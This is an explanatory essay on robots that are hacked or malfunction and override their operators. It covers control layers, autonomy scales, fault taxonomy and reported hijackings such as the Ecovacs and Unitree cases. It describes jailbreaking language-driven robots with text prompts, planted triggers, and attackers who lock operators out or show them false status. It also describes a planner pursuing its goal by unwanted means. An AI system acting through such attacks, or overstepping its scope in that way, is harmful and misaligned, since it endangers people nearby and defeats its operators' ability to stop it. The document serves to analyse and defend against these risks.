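# Ethical risks of robots that are hacked or malfunction and override people

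## How robots are controlled and how control can fail

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and acts physically on the world. Hospitals, factories, warehouses and homes use robots, and nearly every robot has someone who is entitled to command and stop it, such as a surgeon, nurse, line supervisor or owner. The ethical problem of robots that override people begins when that person's commands no longer have an effect, either because an attacker has taken over the robot or because a part or program has failed.

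A hospital robot delivering medicines from the pharmacy might roll past the ward where it should have stopped. A nurse presses "pause" on its touchscreen and a porter cancels the job from the dispatch computer, but the robot keeps heading for the lifts, where a patient is standing. Understanding what has happened to control of the robot takes some engineering. Without a fair idea of that, nobody can answer the question of who, if anyone, now decides where it goes, even though that question sounds moral or legal.

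### The loop and the layers

A robot works in a loop. Cameras, laser scanners and wheel sensors take measurements, software uses them to estimate where the robot is and what is around it, a planner picks the next action, and the motors carry it out. The sensors then measure the result and the loop repeats, usually many times a second. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (*Physical AI*, 2026) treats this feedback as the defining feature of AI that acts in the physical world. The team also points out that errors are harder to recover from there than in a simulation, because a correct estimate may be useless for control if it arrives too late, and because damage such as a chemical spill can't be undone by restarting from a saved state.

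*Model-driven engineering approach to design and implementation of robot control system* (2013) traces the first scheme for connecting sensing to action, "sense-plan-act", to the late 1960s. The robot built a model of the world, planned a course of action and then executed it. Planning was slow, and these robots coped badly with noisy, unpredictable places, partly because such systems don't take account of new observations while carrying out a plan, according to *SkiROS2* (2023), a paper on a robot control platform. In the mid-1980s roboticists turned to reactive controllers, which link sensor input directly to motor output without building an internal model. Most modern robots combine the two approaches in layers, with fast real-time control at the bottom, the sequencing of actions in the middle and planning at the top.

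The bottom layer of the delivery robot consists of the motors, the brakes and a low-level controller, a small program that compares the commanded wheel speed with the measured one and corrects the difference. The controller has no information about wards or patients. The next layer is the planner, or in newer machines an AI model, which chooses the route and the next movement. A network link connects the robot to the dispatch computer and perhaps to distant servers, since many systems spread their computing over the device, nearby computers and the cloud. The outermost layer is the operator interface, which includes the touchscreen, the dispatch console and the stop button.

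When a nurse taps a command on a robot's screen, a program has to receive it, rank it above the current plan and pass it down to the motors. *LAAIR* (2018), a control design for robots that work among people, gives this job to a "reactive control" layer that controls the whole system. This layer supervises the planner and can interrupt the plan when a person engages with the robot. The arrangement is sensible, but it makes the robot's response to commands depend on one piece of software. If that software hangs or somebody rewrites it, the planner and motors can keep working without responding to people. A stop button may avoid the problem by cutting power to the motors directly, but on some robots it only sends another message to the same software.

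### Robots that take instructions in ordinary language

For most of the history of robotics, a programmer decided in advance what a robot could do. When a nurse chose "deliver to Ward 6" from a menu, the robot followed steps an engineer had already programmed. Foundation models have made robots less dependent on such predetermined steps. These models are large neural networks, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on broad collections of text, images and other data and then adapt to many tasks.

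The version built for robots is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a sentence such as "put the tray on the empty trolley" and outputs movements. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, explain that these models treat control as next-token prediction. A chatbot continues a text by predicting one small fragment (a token) after another. A vision-language-action model does much the same with a sequence of image and word fragments, except that its output encodes actions. The developers of RT-2, an early example from 2023, combined a model pretrained on images and language with recordings of robots performing tasks. *Physical AI* reports that the pretraining helped the robot to generalise in the developers' experiments.

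Three things changed for the person giving orders. First, the set of possible commands is no longer fixed, because the robot may act on a sentence that no engineer anticipated. Second, it is harder to explain why the robot did what it did. In a design like *LAAIR*, engineers can trace any behaviour to a readable part of the task description, but a large neural network offers no comparable way to trace behaviour. Third, and most important for security, words and pictures can now work as commands regardless of who supplied them. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could write a text or arrange a visual scene that the model turns into physically dangerous movement, and that defences built for language alone or vision alone may not cover such attacks.

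Fluency with language is also a poor guide to physical competence. A system may explain correctly how to pick up a glass and still be unable to judge its weight or detect that it is starting to slip. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table without any attacker being involved. The model usually still relies on a conventional motor controller and the same sensors, so the robot can fail in all the ways that its predecessors could.

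### Degrees of autonomy

*Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America* (Langman, Capicotto and colleagues, 2021) defines a robot's autonomy as its ability to perform operations and adapt to changes independently of humans. Autonomy comes in degrees, and surgery has one of the clearer scales, with six levels proposed in *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017).

| Level | Who does what | Example |
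|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A tele-operated robot |
| 1: robot assistance | The person keeps continuous control while the robot guides or steadies | A surgical robot with software limits on where the tool can move |
| 2: task autonomy | The person starts a specific task, the robot performs it, the person monitors | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches goes and the robot sews it |
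| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies and the person selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that adjusts to the wearer's intended movement |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robot surgeon that performs an entire operation |

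Most existing surgical robots have low levels of autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 surgical robots in US Food and Drug Administration records from 2015 to 2023. They classified 42 as Level 1, four as Level 2, three as Level 3 and none higher. In July 2026, Yang, Kang and colleagues wrote in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* that the highest level could not yet be achieved.

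The levels are inexact, and sources classify some robots differently. The da Vinci system, in which the surgeon controls every movement of the instruments, is Level 0 by the 2017 definitions, but Lee and colleagues count systems of this kind as Level 1. The disagreement is larger at the higher levels. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) places laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling at Level 4, because the machine carries out a programmed sequence of cuts while the surgeon supervises. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at Level 3. Their reading looks closer to the original wording, which reserves Level 4 for robots that make medical decisions, because a laser that carries out settings chosen by the surgeon makes no such decisions.

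Much of this confusion comes from using a single autonomy level to answer several questions. An international technical report on medical equipment, summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, separately considers whether the machine generates an option, selects it, executes it and monitors the result. The eye laser executes the treatment entirely by itself but plays no part in selecting it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends that any description of a clinical robot include who sets its goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override it and who remains accountable. When a robot has stopped responding to its operators, knowing who can override it is more useful than knowing its autonomy level.

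A robot's appearance is an even worse guide to its autonomy. In July 2026, ABC News (*Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*) reported that two-armed humanoid robots at the University of California San Diego had removed gallbladders from pigs. Human surgeons were controlling the robots' movements remotely, as Curl (2026) noted in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, so the robots belong at the bottom of the 2017 scale even though they looked like independent surgeons.

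A second vocabulary describes the person's position instead of the machine's ability. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) distinguishes three arrangements for uncrewed vehicles. Under direct control an operator steers. Under management by consent the system proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exemption it starts to act at once, and the operator can override it. The more common terms map onto these fairly well:

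- A human is *in the loop* when the machine does not take the action until a person commands or approves it.
- A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- A human is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody is in a position to approve or stop it.

Usage is loose, and some writers say "in the loop" for any human supervision at all.

The delivery robot normally runs with humans on the loop, meaning that staff do not approve each turn it makes but can halt it. Their control depends on a working connection between the pause button and the motors. If a nurse presses the button and nothing happens, the nurse is in practice out of the loop. The scale describes autonomy that designers intended, so this failure does not move the robot to Level 5.

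### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are more or less interchangeable in everyday speech. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of the error, often a defect, though it can also come from outside the system. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) gives an example in which poor lighting (the fault) causes a mistake in face recognition (the error), and the robot then behaves wrongly (the failure). For the delivery robot, the chain could start with dirt on the laser scanner. The robot's internal map then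 shows an empty corridor where the patient is standing, and the robot drives on.

The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at any point. A fault may lie dormant for years until an unusual input activates it, and the software may overwrite the resulting error before it does any harm. In a halt failure the service stops, while in an erratic failure it continues but behaves wrongly. A hospital can tolerate a delivery robot that halts, at least if it does not block a fire door, but an erratic one can injure somebody. Halting can also be dangerous if a robot is holding up a load or a patient. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures that trigger a warning from those that do not. Without a warning, the dispatch screen may continue to show a normal delivery.

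In the same scheme, an attack is a malicious fault that usually comes from outside. To succeed, it normally needs a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. The vulnerability is typically a programming mistake, such as failing to check whether incoming data fit the memory set aside for them. Sometimes a developer chooses to leave protections weak to save money or make the product easier to use. A hijacking therefore usually involves at least two faults, which are rarely caused by the same person.

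Each layer of the robot offers both kinds of trouble.

| Layer | How it can fail without an attacker | How an attacker can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Dirt, glare, a broken camera | False signals, or objects altered to mislead the software |
| Motors and low-level controller | Worn parts, loss of power, a crashed program | Altered control software, or physical interference such as heat or power fluctuations |
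| Planner or AI model | Faulty logic, conditions that nobody foresaw, a misread scene | Crafted text or images, or malicious code planted during development |
| Network link | Messages that go missing or arrive late, distorted or twice | Forged or blocked commands |
| Operator interface and stop button | A wrong button press, a frozen screen, a broken contact | A stolen password, or an insider who exceeds their rights |

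Attacks on a robot's sensors are easy to underestimate because the attacker doesn't have to touch the robot. At a forum that the National Academy of Engineering recorded, the philosopher Patrick Lin gave the example of a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, which can make a machine read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. All of the vehicle's software may still be running as written.

A fault in one layer can also cause errors in another. If a camera fails and sends bad data, a planner that is working correctly can compute a route through a corridor that does not exist, and the planner will appear to be at fault. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research in which the link between symptom and cause was often unclear even to trained roboticists. They also cite a finding that robots in field environments often ran for only a few hours between failures. Hospital corridors are less demanding than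 the field, and reliability may have improved since, but the finding suggests that an ordinary breakdown is the better first guess when a robot stops responding. The nurse in the corridor cannot confirm this by watching, because a frozen touchscreen program, a dropped wireless connection and an intruder sending false commands can all leave the cabinet rolling after somebody has pressed "pause".

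## Designed autonomy and unintended self-operation

The hospital bought the delivery robot to find its own way around, and it was already doing so before anyone pressed "pause". Now, as it rolls past the nurse, the staff can no longer stop it. Somebody watching would probably say that it had started to act autonomously, but using "autonomous" for both situations hides the loss of control, which is the difference that matters most to the patient by the lifts.

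### Three conditions

The US Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), a report by advisers to the Department of Defense, treats autonomy as something that people delegate. They hand a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. The report adds that people must be able to tell whether a deployed system is still working reliably and within its competence, and to act if it isn't. These ideas suggest a definition. *Designed autonomy* is operation without step-by-step human commands that meets three conditions:

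- **Authorisation:** somebody with the responsibility to do so has approved it.
- **Scope:** somebody has specified the tasks, places and circumstances it covers.
- **Withdrawal:** the people responsible can end it.

The delivery robot normally meets all three conditions. The hospital approved it, its job is to carry medicines along certain corridors at walking pace, and the pause button works.

The car industry has a well-developed version of the scope condition, which SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard vocabulary for driving automation, calls the "operational design domain". This is the set of road types, weather, lighting and places for which engineers designed a driving feature. The feature works as designed only when all of these conditions hold.

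A robot need not give up control the instant a person asks. Under *J3016*, a highly automated car may delay handing over the wheel in a tight curve, or while driving in a convoy with gaps too small for a human driver. A car that obeyed every spoken order at once would be dangerous, since a passenger could make it stop dead on a motorway. A delay is acceptable only if the order to stop still leads to a safe end within limits that responsible people chose, which excludes any delay that nobody chose.

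Hacking and malfunction violate different conditions. A *compromise* is unauthorised alteration or control of a robot's software, inputs, AI model or communications, and it becomes a *hijacking* when the attacker directs what the robot does. Hijacking always violates the authorisation condition, because the attacker has no right to give the robot orders, but it may leave the other two conditions intact. For example, if an intruder sends the robot to the wrong ward by its usual route, the robot stays within its scope, and the pause button may still work.

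A *malfunction* is a loss of intended function caused by a fault in hardware, software or communications, with no attacker involved. The hospital did authorise the robot's round, but the robot exceeds the scope of that authorisation if a fault sends it into a corridor it should never enter. A fault can also prevent the hospital from withdrawing authorisation, if the pause command never reaches the motors. Malfunctions and intrusions need different remedies, such as replacing a motor for the first and changing passwords for the second.

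The literature has no settled name for what happens when these conditions fail. "Unintended self-operation" is a descriptive label for a robot operating without, or against, the commands of its rightful operator (the person or body entitled to command and stop it) when nobody responsible has authorised it to do so. "Self" describes only how the robot appears to that operator, because somebody else may be steering it.

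### What roboticists mean by "autonomous"

Most roboticists mean something simpler by "autonomy". Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research articles from four leading venues in their field. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 contained a stated or implied definition, and in 178 of those it meant that the robot ran without a human operator. They distinguish six forms of autonomy, and some articles used more than one.

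| Form | What it measures | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator does while the robot runs | 178 |
| Shared | How far operator and robot both play an intentional part | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides or makes moral judgements | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | How much of the behaviour nobody specified beforehand | 18 |
| Physical | How freely the robot moves, and how long it runs without recharging | 4 |
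| Intentional | How far the robot works towards a goal that it represents internally | 3 |

Separating the forms of autonomy resolves some confusions. Kim and colleagues mention one study in which more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced their trust. They suggest that the first study measured operator involvement and the second measured the robot's cognitive abilities. They also describe a robot that wanders at random. It has full operational autonomy because nobody operates it, but no intentional autonomy because it has no goal.

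The dominant measure of autonomy gives odd results for a robot that has malfunctioned or been hacked. If a broken connection shuts the operator out, the robot's operational autonomy goes up. If an intruder steers the robot manually, its operational autonomy is as low as it would be if a surgeon controlled it. None of the six forms depends on whether the person involved is authorised. This is not a fault in the taxonomy, which was built for studying how people and robots interact, but it means that the authorisation condition has to come from another source.

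Official definitions of autonomy have also shifted. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the Defense Science Board used "autonomy" in a 2012 report to mean automating a function within programmed limits, and stressed that humans supervise all such systems at some level. By 2016 the board distinguished automated systems, which follow fixed rules without deviation, from autonomous ones, which must compose and select their own courses of action. In the later report, the board also conceded that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense.

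SAE International recommends against the term "autonomous" in its standard because the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside communication, and even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users.

### Surprise is not autonomy

People often assume a robot is autonomous because its behavior surprises them. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives a good reason to connect the two. A system that keeps learning after its release depends on data its designers have never seen, so they may be unable to foresee what it will do. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, objects that people debating robots confuse autonomy with unpredictability, since a machine under direct human control can also produce results nobody predicted. Whether a robot's behavior is surprising also depends partly on what the observer expected.

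The two positions are compatible. Asaro may be right that some autonomous systems are unpredictable, but it does not follow that every unpredictable system is autonomous. A loose cable can make a robot arm twitch unpredictably without making the arm autonomous. Similarly, a hijacked hospital robot may surprise patients and staff while doing exactly what the hijacker expects.

### Self-government by reasons

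"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and philosophers usually take it to mean more than working without an operator. In the Kantian tradition, an autonomous being governs itself by principles that it can recognise as valid. Avila Negri calls this the strong sense of autonomy, and performing tasks unsupervised the weak sense, and finds no existing robot that meets the strong one. Kim and colleagues likewise say that Kantian autonomy is not possible for current systems. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (Tamir, 2025) reports that the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies went further, holding that autonomy involves self-awareness and that the word is therefore a misnomer for any artefact, however advanced.

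Wheeler's *Autonomy* takes an intermediate position, treating autonomy as control over oneself, which comes in degrees. It builds on three measures from the philosopher Margaret Boden. A system is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arose within it instead of coming from a designer, and the more it can examine and change them. Wheeler adds that full autonomy would require forming and revising a plan for one's own life. Self-driving cars fall far short of that and are autonomous only in the milder sense that people have ceded some control to them.

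Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, use the strong sense to turn the usual fear of autonomous machines upside down. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Behaviour is autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. An agent's reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are nothing more than necessary conditions for that coherence.
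4. Therefore autonomous action cannot be unethical, and a truly autonomous machine would be an ethical one.

Hooker and Kim begin by distinguishing action from mere behaviour. They count behaviour as action only if it can be explained both by physical causes and by reasons. By their test, a hiccup is not an action, because nobody hiccups for a reason, and neither is anything a mosquito does. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can be an action, even if the remedy doesn't work, because it has a reason as well as physical causes.

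The link to ethics is the idea that a reason's validity cannot depend on who has it. If convenience justifies one person's lie, it justifies the same lie for everyone in the same position. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and they would stop working. The liar is therefore adopting a policy that defeats its own purpose, which Hooker and Kim regard as a contradiction. Their *generalization principle* requires that an agent's reasons be consistent with the assumption that everyone who has those reasons acts the same way. The principle would also apply to machines, because its derivation does not refer to human beings.

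A similar argument leads to a duty to respect the autonomy of others, which applies to robots that override people. Hooker and Kim describe decisions as conditional "action plans", such as crossing the road to catch a bus *if no car is coming*. A robot that drags an unsuspecting pedestrian out of the path of a car does not interfere with that plan. A robot may also stop someone from stealing a phone, because theft is unethical and so, on this theory, not an exercise of agency. But it must not lock its owner in a closet to prevent tax fraud, because that would also prevent many innocent actions.

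On this account, the machine that people fear is independent but not truly autonomous. Hooker and Kim imagine a care robot that puts its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. The robot chose how to pursue its assigned goal without a human operator, but it has no reasons that would pass their test. They conclude that engineers who make machines independent should make sure the machines are also truly autonomous.

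### Objections to the argument

Hooker and Kim's case depends mostly on the claim that ethics is a condition of coherence, which seems to conflate justifying an action with explaining it. Their premise about reasons concerns explanation, but their argument about lying concerns justification. A con man who lies because it is profitable has a reason that would fail if everyone acted on it, yet that reason still explains his lie. Hooker and Kim answer that a self-contradictory policy cannot serve as an explanation. This answer works only if deciding to lie amounts to deciding that everyone should lie, which a critic of Kant need not grant.

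It is also doubtful whether any machine acts for reasons. Hooker and Kim say that a neural network's output causes a robot's behaviour but is not a reason for it. To be autonomous, the robot would have to generate reasons along with its choices and test them. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018), an earlier version of the argument, gives a hypothetical example. A household robot leaves the dishes unwashed, and its owner asks why. The robot replies that its joints are beginning to rust and that a mechanic advised it to avoid water until they have a protective coating. Hooker thinks that if such exchanges routinely go well, the owner can rationally regard the robot as an agent, even if she knows its program and could predict everything it does.

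Robots built on language models can make this test look too easy, because they can produce a fluent reason for almost anything, and fluency is no evidence that the reason helped produce the movement. In Hooker and Kim's example, the designer of a self-driving ambulance writes many narrow rules, each permitting the siren for a particular non-emergency journey at a particular hour. Each rule passes the generalization test by itself, since other drivers would hardly notice. But the real reason behind all of them is to save time, and that fails, because drivers would ignore ambulances that always used their sirens. The generalization test therefore requires the true reason, which is hard to find in an opaque network. Hooker replies that people can be inscrutable too and that everyone spends a lifetime learning to read them, but nobody has had that much practice with robots.

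The older objection that a programmed machine cannot choose is weaker. Hooker accepts that physical causes determine human decisions too, and critics have objected that a close look at those causes seems to leave no real agent. Hooker responds that agency requires a second explanation in terms of reasons, which can hold alongside a complete physical one. This probably doesn't settle the question of free will, but it gives a usable way to distinguish acting from merely moving.

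Even if the argument succeeds, it offers little protection against hacking. It implies that a robot that injures someone unethically is, by definition, not acting autonomously, but this does not prevent the injury. Hooker argues that an ethical machine would not reprogram itself to escape ethics, because doing so would be unethical. Somebody else could still reprogram it, and Hooker accepts that autonomous machines would need safeguards against malfunction like any others. An attacker might not even have to change the program. Suppose an intruder sends an ethical delivery robot a forged message that Ward 9 urgently needs its morphine. The robot could have coherent and considerate reasons for going there, and so be autonomous in Hooker and Kim's sense even while hijacked.

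### Whether control over a robot is always good

True autonomy would also complicate the withdrawal condition. Hooker holds that people would owe respect to an autonomous robot, so its owner could not throw it out for a newer model, or lock it in a closet during a holiday while it was behaving well. Switching it off for repair would be acceptable, because a robot with duties would consent to the repair that let it carry them out. A nurse who pressed "stop" out of unease would have less justification. Hospitals need that button to work without staff having to justify pressing it first, which is a reason to be cautious about building such a machine even if it were possible.

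No current robot raises this problem, but a milder worry applies to some of them. People usually value control over machines as a means to safety. But many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself, and nearly everyone regards complete control over another person as wrong in itself. One argument in robot ethics applies both judgements to robots. When a robot extends its users' agency, keeping it under control is a form of self-control, and losing control of it is a little like getting drunk and then losing control of a car. When a robot looks and behaves like a human, wanting complete control over it may symbolise something objectionable, even if the robot has no interests of its own.

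The first half of this argument fits the delivery robot. The hospital acts through it, so a hijacker takes over part of what the hospital does. The second half is a reason not to give robots a human form unnecessarily. It is a poor reason to weaken the stop button on a humanoid already working among patients, because the robot only symbolises a person and might injure real people.

Different people can also hold different parts of control, which includes understanding a machine, monitoring it, steering it and being able to stop it. An intruder can steer a delivery robot while a dispatcher watches it on a screen and a technician stands close enough to disconnect the battery. SAE International advises against using the word "control" without careful qualification because it has too many technical, legal and popular meanings.

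### Six cases

Three questions separate the cases below: who selects the act, who authorised it and who can stop it.

| Case | Who selects the act | Who authorised it | Who can stop it | Is it autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder steers a robot remotely | The intruder, movement by movement | Nobody entitled to | The intruder, and staff if a stop control bypasses the captured software | No |
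| A planted trigger, such as a hidden response to a certain sign, goes off | The attacker, in advance | Nobody entitled to | Staff, if the stop control works, but perhaps not the attacker | Not in the triggered act |
| An actuator (a part that produces movement) sticks and an arm keeps pressing | Nobody | The operator authorised the task, but nobody authorised the continued pressing | Anyone who can cut the power, if that releases the arm | No |
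| A drone loses its radio link and flies home | The onboard program | The operator, in advance | Perhaps nobody until the link returns or the drone lands | Yes, within the planned procedure |
| A stranger talks a robot into a forbidden task | The stranger chooses the task and the robot's model chooses the movements | Nobody entitled to | Usually staff | Only in how it does the task |
| A working robot's planner pursues its goal in an unwanted way | The planner | The operator authorised the goal but never considered the means | Staff, if they notice in time | Yes, in the engineering sense |

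The attacker who planted the trigger chose what it would do, much as someone who sets a mousetrap decides what will happen to the mouse. The result is easy to mistake for autonomy because no human is at the controls when the trigger goes off. The attacker may also be unable to stop it, so an act that a person chose can be under nobody's control when it happens. Nobody chose the stuck actuator's movement, which is the mechanical equivalent of Hooker and Kim's hiccup.

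The drone is the hardest case for the three-condition definition, because for a while nobody may be able to withdraw its permission to fly. The best answer is that responsible people can set the end of an operation in advance. *J3016* provides an analogy with highly automated cars. When such a car can no longer drive normally, it should bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", such as by pulling onto the shoulder, and some cars have a cruder back-up of stopping where they are. A drone that flies home and lands after losing contact is likewise operating under a permission with a fixed end. If an attacker jammed the link, the drone is compromised but still within its designed autonomy. If it ignores the procedure and flies on, it has passed into unintended self-operation.

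In the case of the persuasive stranger, the robot may still plan its own route, avoid obstacles and choose a grip. Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, points out that someone can sometimes control a self-controlling agent by using outside factors that make it act predictably, without destroying its claim to autonomy. The stranger does this with words, but it is still a hijacking because a person with no authority is directing the robot through its inputs. A nurse could cause the same breach by ordering something the hospital has forbidden, because the right to command a robot covers only certain orders.

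The wayward planner involves neither an attacker nor a malfunction, and it comes closest to what people fear from autonomous machines. It selects among courses of action, as the Defense Science Board requires of autonomous systems. Its owner did ask for dinner, but the task was scoped too broadly because nobody had ruled out using the cat. Machines working as their engineers intended have already caused harm. Wheeler discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. About a second before impact, its software determined that emergency braking was necessary, but automatic emergency braking was unavailable because the engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car behave erratically. Wheeler states that this was not a malfunction.

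The word "autonomous" therefore suits the drone on its planned flight home and the planner that works out its own means, as long as it is used only in the engineering sense. It does not suit the robot with the stuck arm, which nobody is directing. It is most misleading for the robot that an intruder is steering, because that robot may be fully under human control. If the hospital says this robot has "gone autonomous", its engineers will look for a defect in the planner while the intruder still has a working password.

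## Robots taken over by attackers

An intruder with a working password can steer a robot without changing anything inside it. Other attackers rewrite its software, cause false sensor readings or tamper with the AI model that plans its actions. The type of attack affects whether the person in charge notices anything wrong and whether the stop button still works.

| What the attacker changes | What the robot does | What the operator sees | What the operator can still do |
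|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Carries out a stranger's orders, usually within its normal abilities | Movement or speech that nobody ordered, or nothing if the stranger only watches | Cut the power or the network connection, though the app may no longer work |
| Software | Anything the hardware allows, including what its makers ruled out | Whatever the altered software reports | Cut the power, since any stop control that runs through the software is unreliable |
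| Sensor inputs | Acts on a false picture of its surroundings | A robot that reports normal operation but makes an odd choice | Usually stop it or take over manually |
| AI model | Works normally until a hidden condition occurs, or gives altered answers throughout | A robot that passes its ordinary tests | Usually stop it, if there is time, but a restart may not remove the change |

An attacker who controls the software can usually change the other three as well, so the categories describe where an attack begins more than how far it can go.

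### Commands from strangers

In 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes. One owner, Swenson, first thought his machine had a glitch. He reset his password and restarted the vacuum, but it immediately began moving again and shouted racial slurs, according to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*. It ended up switched off in the garage. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* describes two more cases from the same week. In Los Angeles, a vacuum chased a dog around a home while the hackers shouted abuse through its speakers, and in El Paso, another shouted slurs until somebody unplugged it.

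Swenson first guessed that his robot was malfunctioning, as a nurse probably would with the delivery robot, and he tried the usual fixes. Cutting the power worked, both for him and for the owner in El Paso. He noticed the attack only because the attackers made themselves known, and he said he was glad they did, since they could have watched his family in secret. Cyber Daily reports that the alarm meant to tell owners when the camera is in use did not sound.

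The cause remains in dispute. The OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), an entry in an incident database, notes that Ecovacs blamed "credential stuffing", in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services. But security researchers had already told the company about flaws that allowed a takeover, and Australia's ABC had exploited one to watch through a vacuum's camera. A new password normally locks out someone using a stolen one, so the failure of Swenson's reset counts somewhat against the company's explanation. The explanation could still be right, because some systems leave an intruder logged in after a reset.

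In 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with the company. Fortune (2026) reports that DJI's servers then accepted him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched and listened to strangers through the vacuums' cameras and microphones and drawn up floor plans of their homes. He reported the flaw instead, and DJI has reportedly fixed it (Semafor, *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers*, 2026).

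In the other case, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how a researcher known as tokay0 bought two Shark vacuums and showed that credentials from one could control the other. In 24 hours of observing one server region, he then saw replies linked to the vulnerable feature from about 674,000 serial numbers. That figure suggests how far an attack might have reached, but he did not take over those vacuums. The manufacturer fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals exploited it.

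An attacker who breaks into the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, could go unnoticed by the operator or lock the operator out. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes three flaws that an attacker on the robot's local network could exploit. The first would let the attacker watch through the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. The second would let the attacker join the operator's session and partly control the robot without the operator noticing. The third would let the attacker disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. The emergency stop exposed by the first flaw is a command sent over the network, so a disconnected operator presumably cannot use it. When INCIBE published the advisory in July, it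 knew of no fix and listed no attacks that had used the flaws.

Attackers can also take over robots that accept instructions in ordinary language, without breaking into any system. Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that text prompts alone led a range of these robots to perform hazardous tasks, even though their safety filters blocked direct requests for harm.

### Altered software

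An attacker who takes over a robot's software can do more than give it ordinary commands, and may be able to switch off protections such as speed limits and collision sensors. This danger predates current AI models. Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017) reported that researchers at the security firm IOActive had remotely disabled safety features on robots built to work beside people.

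The most serious recent case involves the Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid robot. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways of gaining "root" access, meaning complete control, to the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. One works from a nearby network. The other starts from within Bluetooth range, which is usually some tens of metres at most. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the Spanish agency's record of the Bluetooth flaw, states that an attacker needed neither to pair with the robot nor to have credentials for it, and that the flaw affected firmware up to version 1.5.2. (Firmware is the software built into a device.)

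The attacker needed Unitree's cloud service to get the robot's key. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the service would give any valid Unitree account the key to somebody else's robot because it did not check who owned it. Unitree added the check in July, before Laflamme published. That blocked the Bluetooth attack as he had demonstrated it, but the network route is a separate flaw. A day after publication, nobody had confirmed a fixed firmware version. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme has not checked this, so owners are relying mainly on the manufacturer.

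Laflamme calls the attack "wormable", meaning one compromised robot could infect the next one in range. He tested this with two robots in one room. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier Bluetooth flaw, which other researchers disclosed in September 2025 and also called wormable. It affected two of Unitree's humanoids and two of its robot dogs. Both flaws involved the feature that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. An owner may use this feature only once, but it left robots open to attack by anyone nearby, and fixing one flaw did not secure the rest of the feature.

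An attacker with root access could in principle show the operator a false battery level, camera picture or confirmation that the robot has stopped. Unless the stop button bypasses the compromised computer, someone would have to disconnect the power to stop the robot, which could be dangerous if it has legs and moving arms.

### False sensor inputs

An attacker can alter a robot's sensor inputs without giving it orders or changing its software. Like dirt on the scanner, false signals could keep the delivery robot from detecting a patient, so that it drives towards them. The nurse could still stop it if she saw the problem in time. A dispatcher who watched only through the robot's own cameras might be deceived by the same false signals.

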